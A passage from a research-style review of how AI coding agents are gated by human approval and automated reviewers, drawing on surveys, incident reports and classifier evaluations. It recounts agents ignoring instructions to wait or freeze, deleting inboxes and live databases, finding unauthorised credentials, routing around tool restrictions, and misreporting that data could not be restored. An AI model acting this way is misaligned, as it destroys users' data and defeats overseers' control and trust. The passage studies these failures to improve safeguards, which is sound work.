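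Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons, which together account for only about two-thirds of interruptions, was specifically to prevent harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most of the developers they studied never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did mainly skimmed it. The developers tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long.

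When an action is irreversible, interrupting the agent is a poor substitute for requiring approval beforehand, because a person can only interrupt something that has already started. Experienced users appear to develop a habit of letting the agent work and stepping in when needed, but that doesn't work for the scheduled Friday clean-up, when nobody is there to step in.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

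Anthropic has also compared the outcomes of manual approval and auto mode in real use. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the harm done and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

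Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity cutoff Anthropic tested.

A bigger problem is that both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind. The comparison stands if it flagged both kinds equally often, but the ranking reverses if it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions.

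At the time, users also chose whether to turn on auto mode, and those who did may have had different projects, habits or models from those who didn't. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who adopt a new safety feature early may be unusually careful, but may also use it for long, ambitious jobs with more chances for something to go wrong.

It's also unclear how much people reviewed in the "manual" sessions. Half of users had allow-rules for shell commands, and those commands run without a prompt in manual mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm under manual approval may therefore come from actions that nobody saw, and Anthropic doesn't separate these from the ones a person approved. This hardly matters to a company choosing between the two settings, because people there will use their allow-rules too, but it makes it much harder to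 judge from the results whether people can spot a bad request.

The model's grades are uncertain too. When Tang and colleagues had an OpenAI model rate the severity of damage in 100 cases, it matched the experts' agreed answer only 64% of the time. Two experts working separately agreed with each other on 71%, so the judgment is hard for experts too. Still, random mistakes probably did not create Anthropic's gap. If the grader wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions of both kinds and made no other errors, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a wider gap in relative terms. The result would be misleading only if the grader's errors differed between the two kinds of session, for instance if it rated harm as less serious when the session showed that a safety check had been active.

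The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's 1,053-person test, in which people did much worse than the automated reviewer. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, but publishing the flag rates for each mode would make it much stronger.

### What practitioners say they do

Usage records can't show why someone approved or rejected an action. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions on the subject.

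Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some checked only one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose several answers, so someone who read carefully on some days and skimmed on others could report both. In answer to a different question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading the requests carefully, and suggests that people overestimate their own attention.

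Their decisions depended on what the agent wanted and where it was working.

| Response | Condition or type of access | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | An isolated or controlled environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| | A trusted tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards on risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
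| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator control of the computer | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

These rules are sensible but hard to express in the settings that products offer. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but most would never let an agent see sensitive data, which a standing permission to read files would allow. Whether an action fits the task is even harder to write into a rule, because the same command may suit one task but not another.

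Comparing these answers with the settings files doesn't establish that people act against what they say, because the two sources may describe different people. In the survey, 23.4% would never allow deletion, and in UpGuard's sample, 22.2% of files allowed it freely. Similarly, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again", which is compatible with the survey because only 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission. Yan's experiment is better evidence of a gap between what people say and do, because the same people approved actions that they had earlier said they would never allow.

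### When they stop reading

Respondents said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (76.6%), when a request was unexpected (63.6%), or when they were at work rather than on a personal project (30.8%). In effect, many people skim requests until something stands out. This saves a lot of time, but a dangerous request that looks like earlier ones will get the same quick approval.

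Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate given how people described their own attention. 31.8% watched the agent less closely because it had performed reliably, and 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information.

The interviews suggest why some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. One participant had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another sometimes bypassed the prompts because clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, described generating the code, seeing if it ran, and shipping it without reading anything. This last case has little to do with fatigue, so sending fewer prompts would help only if the deadline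 left time to read them.

### What people want to know about undoing an action

Interviewees saw deletion and system-level changes as risky, but they also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, so that mistakes could be reversed. When an agent asked to delete something, this person wanted to know why and, if there was a good reason, preferred to delete it by hand.

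Salerno and colleagues conclude that a prompt should state whether and how an action can be rolled back, and that irreversible actions should get a stronger warning or an extra confirmation. In the Friday example, "Delete 9,200 records; last night's backup can restore them for 90 days" calls for a different decision from "Delete 9,200 records; no backup exists". Their conclusion is based only on the interviews, since they didn't test such a prompt and report no survey figure on reversibility.

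With the label, people who already skim would have one short fact to look for, the one that most affects how much harm a wrong answer does. The label could be wrong, though, so the information should come from the backup system rather than the agent.

Among the other things survey respondents wanted, a lasting record of the agent's activity was the most popular choice (57.9%), followed by finer control over permissions (56.1%), more transparency in general (47.7%) and a clearer view of what the agent had accessed (45.8%). A record helps people find out what happened and decide whether to renew a permission, but it can't stop an email from being sent.

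### Why repeated approval is a poor guide to what people want

Researchers are working on systems that learn a user's preferences from repeated approvals. Such a system might stop asking a manager who has approved the same request forty times. Salerno and colleagues argue against treating that record as a preference, because the manager may have trusted the agent, been tired or had a deadline. Only a manager who trusts the agent has made anything like a decision about the next request.

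Sometimes people approve actions because they really trust the agent. Two interviewees said they granted a particular agent more trust as they gained experience with it, and ignoring that would waste their time. But even a considered approval may apply only to the setting in which it was given. People who allow nearly everything in a sandbox, where little can go wrong, may want to check the same command on a live system, so a rule that records only the command will misrepresent what they want.

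Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while using Codex to track down a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for a permitted alternative, but someone who clicks "Deny" may mean either "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues recommend giving people separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

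## What incident reports show

Incident reports can show exactly where an approval gate failed, but not how often gates fail. When someone refuses a harmful command, nothing goes wrong, so there is little reason to post about it. Public reports also don't give the total number of sessions in which something could have gone wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm appears in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness not shown to cause harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent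 label all 290, and then checked its work.

They judged that user review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, so about six reports involved both problems. Many people turn prompts off, so the higher count for that group doesn't show that turning them off is more dangerous than answering uninformative ones.

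The cases below fall into four groups, though some fit more than one. A person approved an action without understanding it, the approval requirement was only an instruction to the model, the agent acted through a route that didn't require approval, or the agent treated an earlier approval as covering a new action.

### Approving a command without seeing its effect

In one example from the study, a user asks Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo. The agent writes a short script and asks for permission to run it. The script checks that the file exists, changes the word using a standard editing command, `sed -i`, and searches the file to show the result. To approve this knowingly, the user has to recognize that `-i` overwrites the file, that `../foo` is one level above the current folder, and that nothing else in the script changes anything. The prompt doesn't show the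 script's effect, which is that one line of one file will read "replaced" instead of "hello".

The prompt also offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". This option includes neither the file name nor the edit, so a user who chooses it to fix one word may be allowing the agent to overwrite text in many other files.

This script was harmless, and a programmer could have worked out what it did. Some shorter commands are worse because the prompt doesn't show what they will run. The study gives the example of `cargo build`, the usual command for building a program in the Rust language. The user approves it, as they have many times before. But the project relies on an outside package that an attacker has tampered with, and the build runs a script from that package. The script reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and changes the user's command-line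 settings. Neither the user nor the agent detects this.

A well-rested reviewer would approve this command too, so sending fewer prompts wouldn't help. Prompts that state consequences did better in the experiments described earlier, but they require software that can identify the consequence in advance. The study's proposed system, YoloFS, instead lets the build start, stops the script when it tries to read the key, and asks the user about that file. It also holds all file changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them.

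### The email agent that stopped waiting for permission

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages anyway.

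According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long session to make room for new material, and the instruction to wait was lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had tried to remove every line telling the agent to "be proactive" from its instruction files, but told another user that she might have missed something.

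Compaction is a plausible cause, because 28 of the 290 file reports also involved an instruction that was lost during a long session. But in 38 of the reports, the model ignored an instruction, so keeping Yue's request in context would not have guaranteed that the agent followed it.

The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which Yue said had made her overconfident. The test showed that the model usually obeyed the request in short sessions, but not what it would do once a session grew long enough for compaction.

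Yue's agent seems to have had access to the mailbox without an enforced approval step, although OpenClaw offered one. A January version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) describes a feature that can hold a command until the user approves it. Ordinary software does the checking, so compaction can't remove it. Yue's agent ran its commands without waiting, so the feature was either off or set to allow them. In the later version of the document, commands on the user's own machine still run without a prompt by default.

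Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening. The screenshot that Willison describes shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. She had at least three minutes to intervene, but she could not stop the agent from her phone.

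Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot was meant to move everything older than February 15 to the trash, except messages on a keep list, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

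The next release from OpenClaw (2026) added phrases that stop a run. Judging by its version number, it came out a day after Yue's post. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases include "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that". A phrase works only if it is the whole message. Yue's message at 6:01 would now stop the agent, but the one at 6:02 probably wouldn't.

The change makes the agent easier to interrupt, but it doesn't make the agent wait for approval. The agent's own remedy was weaker. It apologized and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting, but that rule is also just an instruction to the model.

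### The Replit code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and by SaaStr's count gave eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company records.

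The freeze existed only in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce one. The app's test and live versions also shared a database, which Lemkin had not realized, so the agent could reach live data while working on the test version.

The agent deleted Lemkin's data without asking him, and he found it gone when he returned to the project, according to an article reproduced in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent then told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried it and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

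That false answer is also a reason to distrust the agent's explanation of what it did. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent claimed to have "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused the action. The sequence of commands and the shared database are better evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and announced a planning mode in which users could work with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

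Separating the databases matters most because it works even if the model fails to follow any instructions. Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent can't modify the live database, but one indirect route remains. If the agent removes a column or table from the test database, Replit applies the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app. The user therefore approves the removal by clicking "Publish", perhaps without knowing about it.

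### Routes that had no gate

Software can enforce a gate properly and still leave another way to take the same action. In 77 of the 290 file reports, the agent's built-in tools had restrictions that didn't apply to shell commands. An agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print the contents with a shell command. Another 52 reports involved filters based on a command's wording. A filter that blocks the usual delete command, `rm`, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting a file.

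In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. The founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent, Cursor running a Claude model, a routine task in a test environment. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. When a credential didn't work, the agent found another one in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete request to Railway, which hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*.

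Railway already gave customers who deleted the same storage on its website 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by a program deleted it at once, along with the backups stored in the same place. ITPro reported that Railway has since recovered the data and applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Both can be true, since nobody chose to give the agent the credential, but it was in a file the agent could read and allowed the agent to delete everything. An approval gate on Cursor's commands might have helped if Crane had recognized the request as a deletion. The 48-hour delay would have helped whether or not anyone was watching, so it is better suited to unattended work.

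There are few detailed public accounts of scheduled runs going wrong. PocketOS is among the closest cases, because nobody approved the deletion and it took nine seconds, which left almost no time to interrupt it. Having so few accounts is weak evidence that scheduled runs are safe. In the file reports where the researchers could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. Harm from an overnight job may surface days later, when its cause is harder to trace, so it is probably less likely to be reported clearly.

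One near-miss inside Anthropic suggests how large an incident could be. In a long-running session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

### Old permission, new action

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of cases where its agents did something the user hadn't intended. Several began with a real request that the agent interpreted too broadly. The table combines examples from the log with one of the file reports and two actions that the automated reviewer stopped.

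| What the person asked for or allowed | What the agent did or tried to do |
|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete branches (separate lines of work on a program) from the shared server |
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job whose name looked most similar |
| Upload a report to an internal drive | Publish it on a public site after the upload failed |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Grant full administrative control |
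| Turn off Cursor's delete protection to remove duplicate files | Later delete 90% of the project |

The problem is hard to avoid because requests like the first one are ambiguous. An engineer who says "clean up old branches" has authorized some deletion, but may mean only the copies on their own computer. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete command, which could have removed colleagues' work. Asking the engineer "Delete these 14 remote branches?" would have exposed the misunderstanding in a few seconds.

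An automated reviewer can also misjudge what a user has approved. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its own reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

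In the Cursor case, the user created a standing permission by turning off a protection for one job, and the protection was still off when the agent later did something else. A permission limited to the duplicate files, or one that ended with that job, would have prevented this without the user having to remember to turn the protection back on.

OpenClaw has moved toward narrower permissions. "Always allow" now covers only the exact command in the folder where the user approved it. Approvals saved under the older, looser rule stopped working when users upgraded to the August 2026 version or later. For recurring jobs, OpenClaw now lists each standing permission with the job it belongs to, the exact command and the number of uses. If a user revokes a permission from this list, the job's next run will need approval again. Organizations can also set how long future permissions last.

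OpenClaw also checks each approved script before running it and blocks the run if the script has changed since approval. These checks would catch a rewritten clean-up script in the Friday example, but not the March customer import, which changed only the data.

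## Evaluations of automated reviewers that decide what reaches a person

Claude Code and Codex can now send most approval requests to an automated reviewer instead of a person. How much protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer catches actions it should stop, how often it stops actions it should allow, and which cases still go to a person.

These reviewers mostly have to catch agents that overreach while trying to help. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model continue each of 100 real coding sessions towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. Three recent agents averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most concerning, and about 70% of runs got the lowest score. But when an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, it used the colleague's in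 1% to 6% of runs, depending on the agent. A reviewer therefore has to find a few serious cases among many harmless ones.

### How auto mode sorts actions

In March 2026, Anthropic described the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which applies fixed rules first. Claude can read files and search code without review because neither action changes anything. The user's own allow-rules still apply, except those broad enough to permit almost any command.

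Claude can also freely edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that version control keeps the earlier text, so the user can inspect the changes later.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier, Anthropic's name for its automated reviewer. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides whether the action is blocked.

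The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore often can't check facts. If the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

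When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to the November version of Anthropic's *Permission modes*, approving the action in that prompt turns auto mode back on. In March, a command-line run with no user to ask ended when it reached either limit. In the November version, Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

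This kind of escalation lets people correct the classifier when it blocks a good action but not when it allows a bad one, because allowed actions run without anyone seeing them. Users who always want to see a certain kind of action have to write an "ask" rule, which matches the wording of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same push written another way.

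### Fewer false stops, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach, the first stage alone would block about 850 good actions and miss fewer than one bad one on average. Only about one block in 90 would be correct, and users would probably turn the classifier off. With both stages, the classifier would block about 40 good actions and miss one or two bad ones. The company would therefore accept about one extra miss to avoid blocking about 810 good actions.

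With these error rates, the classifier is worth running for much smaller potential losses than a human prompt is. If each check costs one cent and the other illustrative costs stay the same, its break-even loss is about $17, compared with about $310 for a person who catches 90% of bad actions.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Because people had caught some of these cases, the set can't show whether the classifier does better than a person.

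Block rates are as hard to interpret as approval rates. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business-software company, included a block, and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But with a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 actions, all of them safe, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Consent stretched beyond its scope

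In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated consent to something narrower, such as "clean up the PR", as approval for the action.

The classifier has to judge how dangerous an action is and whether the user agreed to it. The second judgment is harder because people rarely list what they don't want. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a risk of authorization, not capability, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage through steps that nobody approved. Stating what the agent is authorized to do seems to help a great deal. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark in which removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%.

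One possible remedy is to ignore what the user said and judge each action by itself. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls. This version missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user's words can make a deletion acceptable, but the classifier may also misread them as permitting a deletion the user never had in mind.

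The central difficulty of any standing permission is deciding whether it covers a later action. In January, the manager did consent to deleting old customer records. The March list of 9,200 comes from the same job, uses the same tool and fits the wording of the January instruction, so a reviewer looking for evidence of consent will find plenty. To refuse the deletion, the reviewer has to work out what the manager had in mind in January, which isn't written in the instruction. With a cap of 500 records, the reviewer would only have to compare the size of the list with the cap.

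Both companies now limit what one approval covers. To clear a block in Anthropic's Claude Code, a user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a user who allows a force-push must also say which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user who overrules the reviewer approves one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

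These rules are sensible, but a model has to apply them. The March classifier already had instructions to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized, and still missed 17% of the overreach. Anthropic's August results include no new figure for real cases of this kind.

A user's restrictions can also get lost. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation at every check, so compaction can remove it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. A deny rule in the settings file would still apply after compaction.

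### Tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that make it hard to tell what the user has authorized. They wrote 128 requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and placed nearby similar jobs, files and services that the user had not authorized the agent to touch. Claude attempted 253 changes, 142 of them unauthorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unauthorized changes (81%).

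Of the unauthorized changes, 51 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files. The other 91 unauthorized changes reached the classifier, which stopped 27 of them (30%). It also stopped 22 of the 69 authorized changes it reviewed (32%), and over the whole test it was no more likely to stop an unauthorized change than an authorized one.

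Results varied by task. For job cancellations, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorized changes and 6 of 57 authorized ones. For service restarts, it stopped 13 of 40 authorized changes. The classifier's limited information is probably part of the reason, because it can't tell whose job the agent is cancelling if it never receives the list of owners.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they made the requests ambiguous on purpose. They also tested a version from April. But "Delete old customer records" is ambiguous in much the same way, so the 17% may be too low for loosely worded scheduled tasks.

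A classifier, like a person who approves `cargo build`, can miss harm that a command's text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in a sealed workspace, then gives the reviewing model a list of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace.

One evaluation compared Caper with auto mode's built-in classifier inside Claude Code, using the same non-Anthropic models for both, so the results reflect the design more than the product people use. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. Of another 102 tasks, in which the harm was hidden in a program that the command ran, 62.7% ended in harm with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper.

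Caper's advantage did not come from refusing more. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins, while the classifier blocked 3.9%. In a separate test outside Claude Code, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it lacked the list of effects and 1.0% when it had the list. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also judged better when the prompt gave them the relevant facts, although they made more false stops.

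The method works only for effects that software can contain and undo. It would not suit payments, for example, because a trial run would send real money. To use it on the Friday clean-up, the company would need a copy of the customer database for the trial run. The list of effects would then show 9,200 missing records, but the reviewer would still have to know that 400 is normal.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

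OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. A separate Codex agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives tool results and can look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could therefore find out who owns a job, but it is also more exposed to text an attacker has planted.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in the earlier example of 10,000 actions, Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

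The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. It refused the other 0.9%, but the share it wrongly refused is probably smaller, because staff may have carelessly approved some requests that should have been refused.

OpenAI used artificial cases to measure how often the reviewer caught dangerous actions, because its internal traffic contained too few of them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three attack categories. That second rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added categories such as deletion and data tampering, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

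OpenAI's 90.3% and the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic tested on real cases that had already caused trouble, while OpenAI generated its own, and artificial overreach may be easier to recognize. The two companies also reviewed different sets of actions.

Auto-review stops Codex's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. It never examines what happens inside the sandbox, which must contain any damage there. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review is no defense against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

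If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox slightly or adding a narrow rule, such as one for a single test command. This reduces the number of requests without making the reviewer less strict.

### Who has auto mode by default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on its Team plan. In the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company recommended using the mode in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

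On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By November, it was the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, and organizations could turn auto mode off.

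In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The illustrative costs support this advice even if people review badly. Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a $100,000 loss and the classifier misses 17% of these, leaving an expected loss of $17 per action. A person who catches only 5% of what the classifier misses, as Anthropic's testers did, would save 85 cents per action at a cost of about 28 cents. More than $16 of the expected loss would remain, so the company would still need a backup.

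Making auto mode the default also makes the advice harder to follow. Under manual approval, a high-stakes action normally waits for approval unless the user has created an exception. Under auto mode, the user has to foresee the action and either switch modes or write a rule beforehand. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for most work but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings.

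### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that the companies are testing their own products. Anthropic sells the agent, built the classifier and ran the study in which the classifier stopped 89% of planted commands and people stopped 13.6%. But Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number", which suggests it wasn't only trying to advertise.

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode with artificial attacks in a two-week trial. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, whose miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks that Apollo had shared.

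A second company, Trajectory Labs, found that none of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts.

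Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that an 89% catch rate still misses 11%, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The two approaches work together, since a sandbox limits the damage from whatever the classifier misses. Anthropic also recommended isolated environments, but a default setting reaches even people who never set one up.

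Automated review also changes who is responsible. When the classifier, rather than a person, allows a harmful action, nobody has approved it, and the user bears the loss. Anthropic tells users that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, which leaves users to determine in advance which operations are sensitive.

Approval from someone who hasn't read the request identifies a person to blame but doesn't make the action any safer. It is also easier to audit a model's decisions than to check whether a person was paying attention. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, so a company can check later what the automated reviewer allowed and adjust its policy.

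In Claude Code, a developer's personal exception can override the organization's ordinary block rules for the classifier. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules in centrally managed settings, because the software applies them before the classifier runs and developers can't override them.

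## Earlier research on warnings, medical alerts and automation bias

Researchers studied how people respond to warnings and machine advice decades before AI agents existed. Their studies include millions of real decisions, some of which could have harmed someone. But they concern browsers, prescriptions and X-rays, and the differences between those settings and approval gates affect how well each result applies.

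### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people ignored every warning, as many security specialists then assumed. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to reach the site, for 25.4 million full-page warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed to users who had agreed to share data.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
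|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but an SSL warning often meant only that a harmless site was misconfigured. Permission prompts for routine commands are more like SSL warnings, because most of them appear for harmless commands.

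Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, partly because Firefox saved exceptions by default while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. The same behavior could therefore produce different rates. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites that failed the check, without letting users proceed, which removed warnings that people might have heeded. An agent's approval rate similarly depends on which requests the software blocks, or approves from a saved decision, before anyone sees them.

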